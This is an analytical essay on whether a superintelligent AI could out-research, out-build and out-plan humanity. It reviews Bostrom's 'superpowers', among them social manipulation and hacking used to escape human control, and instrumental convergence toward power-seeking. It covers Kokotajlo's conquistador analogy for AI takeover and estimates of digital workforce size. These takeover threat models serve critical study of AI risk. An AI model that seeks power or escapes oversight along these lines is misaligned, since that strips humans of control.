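# The strategic advantage of very high intelligence: whether superintelligent systems could out-research, out-build and out-plan humanity

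## What the claim says and what it assumes

An artificial intelligence (AI) system far more intelligent than any person might gain knowledge, invent technologies, acquire resources and make plans much faster than human institutions can. Writers on AI risk make a weak and a strong version of this claim. In the weak version, the system or the people directing it would have a large advantage over everyone else, such as great wealth and new medicines and weapons years before others have them. In the strong version, the advantage would be decisive, meaning large enough to dominate the world completely despite any remaining opposition. This is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes as a state in which the leading actor can hold its lead indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global one.

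In this debate, intelligence means the ability to reach goals across many kinds of problem by learning, reasoning and planning. It includes creativity and social intuition as well as the skills tested in exams. Power means the ability to bring about outcomes against opposition, and it depends on resources and position as well as intelligence. A brilliant prisoner has a lot of intelligence but very little power, and much of the debate is about whether a sufficiently intelligent prisoner would remain powerless.

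As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a superintelligent system, and experts disagree about when anybody will. In CBS News' September 2026 report *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks superintelligence could arrive within one to ten years, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute considers today's systems "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. The argument does not depend on who is right, because it is about what a superintelligent system could do if somebody made one.

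### Models, agents and compute

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from a very large set of numbers. A training process sets these numbers by running the program on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting them until the outputs are good. The computing power used in this process, called training compute, largely determines how capable the model is. Running the finished model takes further computing power, called inference compute, which limits how many copies can run at once, how fast they run and how long each can spend on a problem. A developer who has trained one excellent artificial engineer can therefore run as many copies of it as the available computers allow.

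A language model, the kind inside chatbots, produces text and then stops. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the usual setup, in which a person states an objective in plain language, the model develops a plan, and software automatically carries out the plan and updates it in response to feedback from the environment. The argument is mostly about agents, since a system that only answers questions acquires nothing by itself, although the person reading the answers might.

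### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition quoted in full in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind and people with no need to invent anything else. He also thought that human survival depended on building one early.

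Many quotations of Good stop at that point and omit the end of his sentence, where he makes the whole promise conditional on the machine being "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. A book excerpt on Bookmate, an e-book service, includes this ending.

In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard definition of a superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters (as quoted by an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

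These definitions set different standards. Good compared his machine with any single person. A petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, refers to outperforming "all humans", which could mean each human in turn or humanity together. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined would certainly count. A system could beat every living chemist at chemistry and still know less, and get less done, than the chemical industry. The weak conclusion requires only a comparison with individuals or teams, but the strong one requires a comparison with organized humanity, including its laboratories, armies and existing computers. A definition that mentions only individuals is therefore not enough to support the strong conclusion.

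Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* refines the definition by counting a system as superintelligent if, in every cognitive domain, it is either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. He gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence can do no more than play perfectly and draw. It is an open question how many of the activities that matter for power have such a low ceiling, and this question comes up again with almost every premise below.

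### Three forms and six superpowers

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a detailed computer emulation of a human brain that runs at ten thousand times biological speed and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Companies, governments and academic fields are modest collective intelligences, and a superintelligent version might be a research field with millions of tireless members who share results immediately. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at any speed or in any number, much as a larger or faster troop of chimpanzees would presumably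 still not produce algebra.

The three forms have different strengths. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter with added notes, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom himself thought the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do right away, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others.

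Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* excludes companies and the scientific community from its definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects and because they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This is a fair point about conversation, but it does less to show that a superintelligence would outperform the scientific community at science, which is the comparison that matters here.

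Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" to describe what such an intellect might do with its abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarizes how a system trying to take control of the world could use each one.

| Superpower | Use |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
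| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering what people do, escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing computing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning the money that pays for everything else |

Bostrom called an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. By this standard, breaking into computers better than any human team would not be enough to give an AI agent a hacking superpower. People often confuse these two levels of ability when they make claims about present or near-future systems.

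However, a system might not need to start with all six abilities. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that a system with extreme skill at social manipulation could recruit human researchers to improve it. A system could also raise a lot of money through hacking or ordinary business, then hire the same researchers with merely human-level persuasion. Bostrom also thought that a system strong in AI research might build its own social skills. If a system can use one ability to gain another this easily, a list of separate obstacles overstates the difficulty. But gaining abilities this way takes time, and other people can see some of the steps, such as renting a data center or recruiting a laboratory.

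### The nine premises

Bostrom's three-page essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with the later book, contains nearly the whole argument. It argues that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, and that machines could be faster, better designed and easy to copy. Such machines would quickly invent all sorts of technologies and would also excel at planning and persuasion. The argument is even shorter in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' views about AI risk into chains of steps, found one chain among four speakers that runs roughly as follows: AI surpasses human intelligence, a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit lesser ones, so humans cannot control or contest it, and catastrophe may follow. This chain leaves out factories, money, rival governments and the time that experiments take. Stated in full, the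 argument has nine premises.

1. Intelligence is a main source of power. The evidence most people reach for is the human position among animals; Bostrom (2016), in *Superintelligence*, points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a much larger growth in brain size came before modern humans and brought no such gain in power.
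2. Digital minds can have far more intelligence than people, through speed, numbers, coordination or better thinking.
3. The gap could open quickly. The reason usually given is that AI systems could take over the research that improves AI systems.
4. Greater intelligence would speed up discovery, even where discovery depends on data and on slow experiments.
5. It would also speed up the step from discoveries to usable technology. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' reply that the most brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production.
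6. It would speed up the gaining of resources, above all money, machines and energy.
7. It would bring much better planning, forecasting and persuasion.
8. Human institutions could not respond in time. Companies, courts, regulators and armies would notice too late, or would notice and fail to act.
9. All of this together would overcome all opposition, including opposition from people who have nearly equal AI systems or nuclear weapons.

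The weak conclusion needs few of these assumptions. If intelligence brings some power, and digital minds can have much more intelligence, then a large benefit in any one of the four activities (discovery, technology, resources, or planning and persuasion) is a large advantage, even if it develops slowly. A company whose AI systems found twice as many good drugs as its competitors' would have a large advantage even if the difference had taken fifteen years to build up and regulators had seen it happening.

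World domination is much more demanding. Without a fast-opening gap, rivals have time to build similar systems, and the leader has only a small lead. Without the step to technology, the system produces excellent scientific papers but no new weapons or factories. If institutions can respond in time, they can cut off its power and money, or at least arm themselves. A system could also satisfy the first eight premises and still fail at the last, because opponents can hurt a stronger party badly enough to deter it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that competitors might steal the model and that threatened nations might resort to sabotage or missile strikes.

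"Nearly all" is accurate because there are exceptions. A system with extraordinary powers of persuasion might get people to build things for it, and so need less industrial ability of its own. A slowly growing lead could also become decisive if every rival stopped making progress.

Suppose a reader gives each premise a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it. All nine then hold with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. The three that a large advantage needs (the first two and any one of the four activities) hold with probability 0.9³, or about 73 percent, and somewhat more if the other three activities are counted as alternatives. At 80 percent each, the figures drop to 13 percent and 51 percent. These numbers are illustrations, and the gap between the two conclusions is more reliable than any of them. The method itself deserves a little suspicion, because splitting an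 argument into more steps makes almost any conclusion look unlikely, and multiplying ignores the ways one ability could substitute for another.

Lists of machine advantages do not close that gap by themselves. One such list, by the researcher Kaj Sotala, includes faster hardware, the ability to rewrite one's own algorithms, and easy copying. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) described the list as a reasonably powerful case for what it called the "Decisive Advantage Thesis", but added that the advantages must also be of a kind that leads to runaway self-improvement or catastrophe. Machines have been faster than humans at arithmetic for eighty years, for example, without either result.

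People who hold the strong version tend to build the missing premises into their examples. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* collects several of these examples. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, but he assumes that a rapid intelligence explosion has already begun. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues write that a nation with "sole possession" of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Their example assumes that rivals can be kept from getting the same technology, which is much of what the argument has to establish.

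### Capability, aim and power

All nine premises are about what a system could do. Arguments about AI catastrophe also need premises about what it would want to do. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology map of the book's central argument, treats the two separately. Its capability premise is that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. Two other premises, instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, are about aims. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence does not determine final goals, so a very intelligent system could want nearly anything. The distinction matters because, as the IEET commentary explains, a system with hostile goals but no more means than an ordinary person would be no more worrying than hostile people already are.

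Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same things are useful for very different goals. More money, more computers and continued operation would help an agent prove theorems or run a hospital well, and would help with almost any other task. Bostrom defines convergent goals as those that raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them (quoted in Thorstad, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). Tarsney gives a more exact definition, in which an agent's final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favored over another and every possible set of preferences given some chance. Something is a convergent instrumental goal if a rational agent with such goals would more likely than not pursue it. The reasoning doesn't assume greed or hostility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*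 (2026) stresses that the result is conditional, because resources can be useful to a system under some objectives and constraints without every capable AI having to seek power.

Thorstad thinks the usual argument for catastrophe combines three separate claims: that power might help an agent reach its goals, that the agent might actually pursue power, and that it might pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI agent could have several goals as well. He finds that leading informal and mathematical arguments for the third claim fail to establish it. Tarsney is more sympathetic, but he proves that in many situations nobody can say which option gives an agent the most power without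 first knowing what the agent wants. The idea that agents with different goals would all seek power therefore often predicts little. He argues that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the argument about motives depends partly on the argument about capability, because how much we should expect a system to seek power depends on how much it could get.

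The advantage would matter just as much if the system had no troublesome aims and did exactly what people told it. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because he feared that several would come into conflict. Rendall and colleagues describe the modern form of the worry, in which a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present system of independent states with a hierarchy. If the AI escaped control, it might sit at the top itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in a post quoted by CBS News that even successful control would produce "the most intense concentration of power in human history", since the systems would obey a tiny handful of people.

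Human direction changes how much the argument relies on its nine premises. A government that commands a superintelligent system already has an army, tax revenue, laboratories and the legal authority to requisition more, so the argument relies much less on the premise about gaining resources than it would for a system acting alone. Many of the institutions that might have stopped the system are also on the government's side, though it still faces other governments.

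## Is intelligence the source of human power?

The first premise, that intelligence is a main source of power, usually rests on a comparison between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people and horses are faster, yet people decide where both live and how many of them there are. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. If that is right, a system that exceeded human intelligence by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees should be able to dominate people in the same way.

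### The argument from species

Written out, the inference has five steps, and each has its own weak point.

1. Humans dominate other animals. This is clearly true of large animals and much less true of small creatures that breed quickly. People have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, and have never got rid of rats or mosquitoes.
2. Strength, speed and natural weapons do not explain this dominance. However, hands that grip tools and a throat that forms words are bodily advantages too. A dolphin with a human mind would still find it hard to light a fire.
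3. Intelligence explains it. The rival explanation is that knowledge built up over many generations does most of the work.
4. What happened between humans and animals would happen wherever the gap in intelligence is large enough. This generalizes from a single case.
5. A superintelligent system would be above humans in the same respect and by a comparable distance. But intelligence might have a threshold, such as the ability to reason and communicate about anything at all, which humans have crossed and other animals have not. There may be no second threshold of that kind for a machine to cross.

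The simple version of the argument also has trouble explaining why human dominance took so long. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so they spent about 96 percent of that time as hunter-gatherers in small numbers. They probably helped drive mammoths and other large animals to extinction, but they controlled very little of the planet. Human brains have hardly changed since farming began, while human power has grown enormously. People who expect great things of superintelligence see this history as an acceleration, in which each advance brought the next one sooner. It is at least as good evidence that something other than raw brainpower was growing.

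Bostrom's book argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity separates humans from other apes and brought a spectacular gain in power. In *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015), a review of the book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that earlier brain growth had brought no such gain. A mouse's brain weighs roughly 0.4 grams, a chimpanzee's 400 grams and a person's 1,350 grams. Chimpanzees have a thousand times as much brain as mice but hardly more control over the world, whereas the little more than threefold increase from chimpanzees to humans led to cities and nuclear weapons. Davis therefore asked what would follow if a superintelligence were to people as an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants are much cleverer than mice but do not rule over them.

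Defenders of the argument can answer that brain weight is a poor measure of intelligence, and that humans gained a general ability to reason that elephants lack. This is probably right, but it is another version of the threshold idea, and it leaves the effect of further gains in intelligence unknown.

A threshold could even make it easier for AI to take over. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economist Noah Smith observes that humans took over the planet with worse short-term memory than chimpanzees and worse hearing than rabbits, so an AI would not have to beat people at everything. He suspects that people may already be near the theoretical maximum at some tasks, such as finding patterns in sparse data, and that machines' largest advantages will be in speed, memory and calculation. Smith would bet that AI could take control of the Earth today if it had three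 things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the industry that produces AI. Robots and factories are resources, so even this confident version of the argument requires more than intelligence.

### Knowledge pooled over generations

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the main rival explanation of human success in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans are not especially good at solving problems alone, and that the species did well because people learn from one another. Each generation copies the know-how of the one before, keeps what works and adds a little. Anthropologists call the result cumulative culture, a stock of tools, recipes, habits and rules that no single person could invent in a lifetime.

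Some of his most striking evidence comes from explorers who died in places where other people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin's expedition entered the Canadian Arctic with two ships and 129 men. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all the men died. Inuit families had lived in the region for centuries. They knew how to find seals' breathing holes, make harpoons from bone and antler, build snow houses, and sew skins into warm clothes. Franklin's men had excellent equipment for their day and several years to work these things out, but they failed. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in the early 1900s, learned from the Inuit, and came home.

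The Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861, lacked local knowledge of how to prepare food. On the return journey the explorers ran out of food beside a creek where the Yandruwandha people fed themselves without much trouble. The explorers saw the Yandruwandha make flour from a fern called nardoo, so they ground nardoo too, ate several pounds of it a day and grew steadily weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers left out the preparation steps the Yandruwandha used to remove much of the danger. Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

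Through generations of trial and copying, people at the creek had arrived at a safe recipe, though none of them could have explained the chemistry that made it safe. Henrich argues that much of what people know developed this way.

He also relies on experiments. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees did about as well as the children on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better at learning by watching someone else.

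But the explorers' stories compare people with other people. Franklin's officers were presumably about as intelligent as the Inuit, so their deaths show that ordinary human intelligence can fail for a few years without local knowledge. A mind far above the human level might have found a safe way to prepare nardoo after a few experiments, or it might have starved too, and we cannot tell which from these cases.

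Henrich's account still depends on intelligence. Chimpanzees could live beside the Inuit for a thousand years without learning to build a snow house, because learning to build one requires following, remembering and repeating long sequences of actions. The ability to learn is part of intelligence as this debate defines it. If Henrich is right, intelligence gives a species power mainly by letting it absorb and pass on a large stock of knowledge, and much less by letting individuals invent things from scratch.

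AI systems pool knowledge too, perhaps better than people do. A language model learns from much of what humanity has written. Smith notes that an AI can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once, while a person can master only one or two. Copies of a model can also share what they learn, as the next section explains.

This reply saves the premise but changes the argument. Chimpanzees cannot use human knowledge, but humans opposing an AI system would still have the libraries it had learned from. The system's advantage would depend on how much new knowledge it could produce, how quickly, and whether it could keep that knowledge to itself. Producing knowledge takes experiments, equipment and time as well as thinking. The written record also has gaps, so a system that knew about nardoo only from Wills's journal could easily have repeated his mistake.

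### Test scores, pay and high office

If intelligence brings power, more intelligent people should have more power on average. Income and high office are rough measures of power, and the Nordic countries have unusually good data on how both relate to intelligence, because their armies gave intelligence tests to most young men at around 18.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. According to CORDIS's *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?*, a European Union summary of the research, the test covered verbal understanding, technical comprehension, spatial ability and logic, and the wages were those the men earned between the ages of 35 and 45. Average ability rose with wages over most of the range but levelled off above about €60,000 a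 year, at one standard deviation above the mean, a level that roughly one man in six exceeds. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them, although Linköping University (2023) reports that they earned twice the average wage of the top 2 to 3 percent.

The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden, or to the Swedish data. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö made the same comparison for more than 300,000 Finnish men who had taken a similar military test. His results look almost identical to the Swedish ones below the top tenth of earners, but within the top tenth, average scores kept rising, and faster than before. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Terviö calls the difference between the two countries a mystery.

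Both results are about how clever high earners are, but the premise is about how much more people achieve when they are cleverer. Terviö found that average earnings rise with ability at every level, and most steeply near the top. This is compatible with the other two results. If luck varies much more than ability does, the very highest incomes will go mostly to the luckiest people, even though greater ability raises a person's expected earnings. Terviö also cites Finnish research on patents, which found that about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, against less than 1 percent of men below the median. Patenting is probably more relevant than pay to an argument about technology.

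*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, uses data on 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83 percent of the population in cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. He scored higher than 92 percent in noncognitive ability, a psychologist's rating of qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. In predicting who became a chief executive, noncognitive ability had a weight of 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. An extra centimeter of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

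The heads of large companies earned about twelve times as much as the general population, but Adams and colleagues could attribute only about a tenth of that premium to these three traits together. For every large-company chief executive, more than a hundred other managers had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive but did not reach such a post during the seven years of the study.

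*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 200,000 Swedish political candidates, about 50,000 of whom won office. Measured ability rose from losing candidates to council members, to mayors, to members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament scored as far above average as people in elite professions. Politicians also scored higher than their siblings, so a privileged family cannot be the whole explanation.

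Cognitive ability is one of several advantages that help people into powerful positions, and there are far more able people than positions. A clever manager gains the power of a chief executive only when a board appoints him, and a clever candidate has to win an election. A machine would face the same kind of obstacle unless it could get around such gatekeepers or already worked for someone in a powerful position.

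Beyond that, these studies reveal little about superintelligence. The people in them all had the same kind of brain, thought at roughly the same speed and had the same number of hours in a day. They also competed with one another, so part of the advantage of being clever disappeared when their rivals were clever too. IQ scores make the problem worse because they only rank people against each other. Someone with an IQ of 130 has outscored about 98 percent of the population, but is not 30 percent more intelligent than average. There is no sound way to extend that scale to a mind outside the human range.

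Intelligence can have a large effect that doesn't show up in comparisons within the narrow human range. Small differences in eyesight have little to do with who becomes a great biologist, yet the microscope made whole branches of biology possible. Superintelligence might extend human abilities as much as the microscope did, so a weak relation between test scores and pay is a poor reason to think it would be harmless. Likewise, the higher earnings of more intelligent Finns give little reason to think that a much more intelligent machine would take control of Finland.

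### Conquest by small groups

Small groups have sometimes gained power over much larger ones. Kokotajlo wrote an essay about three such cases, all from the early sixteenth century, to counter the idea that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. About two years later, he and his allies took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people in an empire of several million. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did. Even so, by 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around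 the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo thinks that better technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training would have taken over all of Mexico. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he adds that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, and that many of the Spaniards exchanged their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He thinks they also had strategic and diplomatic cunning. They knew when they could get away with breaking their word, and how to persuade one local ruler to join them against another. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". An invader can start with a small force, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

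If the same is true of AI, a system might not need new physical technology. Kokotajlo suggests that better software for drones, cyberwarfare, intelligence work and propaganda could be enough. He imagines a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

Historians give much more weight to local allies than the popular story of the conquest does. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that the peoples of Mexico were rivals who used the newcomers against each other for their own aims. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had good reason to see the war as their own victory over the Aztecs, and they kept a favored status under Spanish rule. For years afterwards the Spaniards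 governed largely through local elites and existing systems of tribute. Kokotajlo agrees that allies were crucial, and counts winning them as part of the conquerors' skill. That is reasonable up to a point, but the allies already hated Aztec rule when Cortés arrived.

The objection Kokotajlo has met most often is that the conquests owed much to disease. Europeans brought smallpox to people with no immunity, and popular histories by Jared Diamond and Charles Mann treat epidemics as a main cause of those societies' collapse. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fought his way out of their capital, that it killed his allies too, and that no plague helped Afonso. This answer is stronger for the Indian Ocean than for the Americas. Smallpox killed an Aztec emperor and many of the capital's defenders before the final siege. In Peru, Pizarro would have met a united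 empire ten years earlier, but he arrived after an epidemic and just after the end of a civil war between two brothers, which had left the empire divided.

These objections don't apply to Afonso, but he was attempting something smaller. He wanted ports rather than empires, he had better ships, and he got more support from home than the other two. Kokotajlo also mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly died the same way. An AI that needed as much luck as they had would be dangerous, but it would often fail.

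The sources for Spanish cunning also call for some caution. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. Their writers wanted to look brilliant and justified, so they may have exaggerated how far they outwitted their enemies.

A more basic problem with using these conquests to support the premise is that the Spaniards and Portuguese were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo does not claim that they were, and attributes their cunning to experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow. That experience is cumulative culture, which the Inuit had and Franklin lacked. The conquests show that an attacker that starts with very few resources can win if it has some advantages and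 its opponents are divided. To extend the argument to AI, Kokotajlo adds that an intelligence advantage would "perhaps" bring the same benefits as an experience advantage. This is plausible, since a quick learner needs less experience, but it is what the premise claims, so the conquests cannot be evidence for it. Kokotajlo himself says the cases are suggestive and prove nothing about AI.

### Davis on unlimited power

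Davis's second objection to Bostrom concerns how much power intelligence can bring. He thought Bostrom treated a superintelligence as practically omnipotent, able to outwit the united efforts of eight billion people, and that nothing about intelligence justifies this. Intelligence helps when there is a better plan to find and the means to carry it out. It cannot make a signal travel faster than light, and it probably cannot forecast the weather a year ahead. The brilliant prisoner of the previous section may understand the lock perfectly but have no tool to open it.

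How far intelligence can make up for missing resources depends on the opponent. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen can still easily beat a beginner, but would normally lose to another grandmaster. People have experience defending themselves, and they would start in the better position against a superintelligent system because they own the power stations and computers it needs to run.

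Kokotajlo's cases answer part of this objection. Cortés won despite being far from omnipotent. He lost many of his men and nearly lost them all. But Davis was writing about united opposition, which Cortés never faced, because most of his army came from the region he was conquering. A system that could also recruit some of its opponents would need a much smaller advantage than one that had to defeat them all.

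## Speed, copying and coordination in digital minds

An AI system that needed more workers could run more copies of itself, if it had enough computers, whereas Cortés had to recruit most of his army from the people he was attacking. The second premise of the argument is that this and other differences between software and brains let digital minds have far more intelligence than people, either in a single system or in a large group working together.

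### What software can do that brains cannot

Bostrom's 2014 book divides the advantages of digital minds into hardware and software. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 meters per second or less, while optical signals between processors travel at the speed of light. Computers can also be as large as a warehouse, while the skull limits the size of a brain. The software advantages Bostrom lists are editing, copying, shared goals, shared memories and new mental modules specialized for tasks that evolution didn't prepare humans for. Sotala's 2012 paper lists many of the same advantages and adds some human handicaps, such as biased reasoning. Both lists predate today's language models, which have some of these advantages and lack others.

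Digital minds so far have a much smaller advantage in serial thought, in which each step has to wait for the one before, than their hardware suggests. Processors cycle ten million times as fast as neurons fire, but a language model does an enormous amount of arithmetic for every token, the fragment of text (usually a little shorter than a word) that it reads or writes in one step. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 estimate by a group that studies trends in AI, puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 500 tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is twelve times as fast, but it also needs more tokens than a person does. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, that takes between 17 minutes and almost three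 hours. Faster chips and models that use fewer tokens would shorten these times, but nobody has a system that thinks like a skilled engineer at ten thousand times the speed.

Current systems work without rest, so an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week of about 40 hours. But a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and on a long job it loses track of early decisions unless a person or some software keeps good notes.

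Copying is the advantage today's systems have most fully. A human expert takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and the next one takes just as long. Once a developer has trained a model, making another takes no longer than copying a large file, and the copy starts work with all the knowledge of the original.

What a copy learns after it is made is harder to pass on. Copies can already share code, experiment logs and written notes better than most human offices do, but each copy has to find the right note and fit it into its context. A developer can also collect the records of many copies and train the next version on them, though that takes time. Bostrom's idea of shared memory, in which one mind directly acquires another's experience, is mostly not yet possible.

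Editing is also only partly possible. Developers can train a model further, keep the old version, and go back to it if the change was a mistake, none of which anyone can do with a brain. They can't rewrite a skill like a line of code, because it is spread over billions of numbers and people understand very few of them individually. The closest thing to a new mental module is a tool, such as a calculator or a program that checks proofs. Editing probably matters most in the long run because it might improve the quality of thinking, while the other advantages increase its amount or speed.

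### The size of a digital workforce

The usual way to estimate how many digital expert workers one company could run is to divide the inference compute available in a day by the compute needed for a day of expert work.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used about 44 percent of them to run models. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed that they used only 5 to 30 percent of their capacity. This gives about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

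Suppose each token takes 500 billion operations and an hour of expert work takes 300,000 tokens. An expert-hour then takes 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the company can run about 67 million expert-hours a day, equivalent to about eight million people working eight hours each. Epoch AI's own calculation, which allows for uncertainty in the inputs, gives a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

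| Assumption | Value | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used to run models | 44 percent of the total | Using all of them gives 2.3 times as many workers |
| Useful work per chip | 5 to 30 percent of capacity | The workforce rises in proportion, sixfold across the range |
| Operations per token | 100 to 600 billion | A model ten times as costly to run gives a tenth as many workers |
| Tokens per expert working day | 240,000 to 8 million | The low figure gives 33 times as many workers as the high one |
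| Customers | None; every running model is a worker | Keeping half the capacity for customers halves the workforce |
| Range of work | Only tasks the AI can already do | For other tasks the figure has no meaning |

The supply of tokens is the firmer half of the estimate. Epoch AI checked it against ChatGPT's traffic, and about four billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for business customers, came to about the same total, some 20 trillion tokens a day. The conversion into workers is much less certain. If a person's day is worth 240,000 tokens, the speed of human thought, the answer is about 80 million workers. Counting the tokens that GPT-5 used on real tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. An older method, dividing the company's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000, or one-seventieth of the median. (Epoch AI describes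 the gap as 500-fold, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that one developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The calculation in their supplementary material follows Epoch AI's method, so the two estimates are not independent. It divides 10¹³ tokens a day by 500,000, the average number of tokens that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. This gives 20 million researchers, or 2 to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way.

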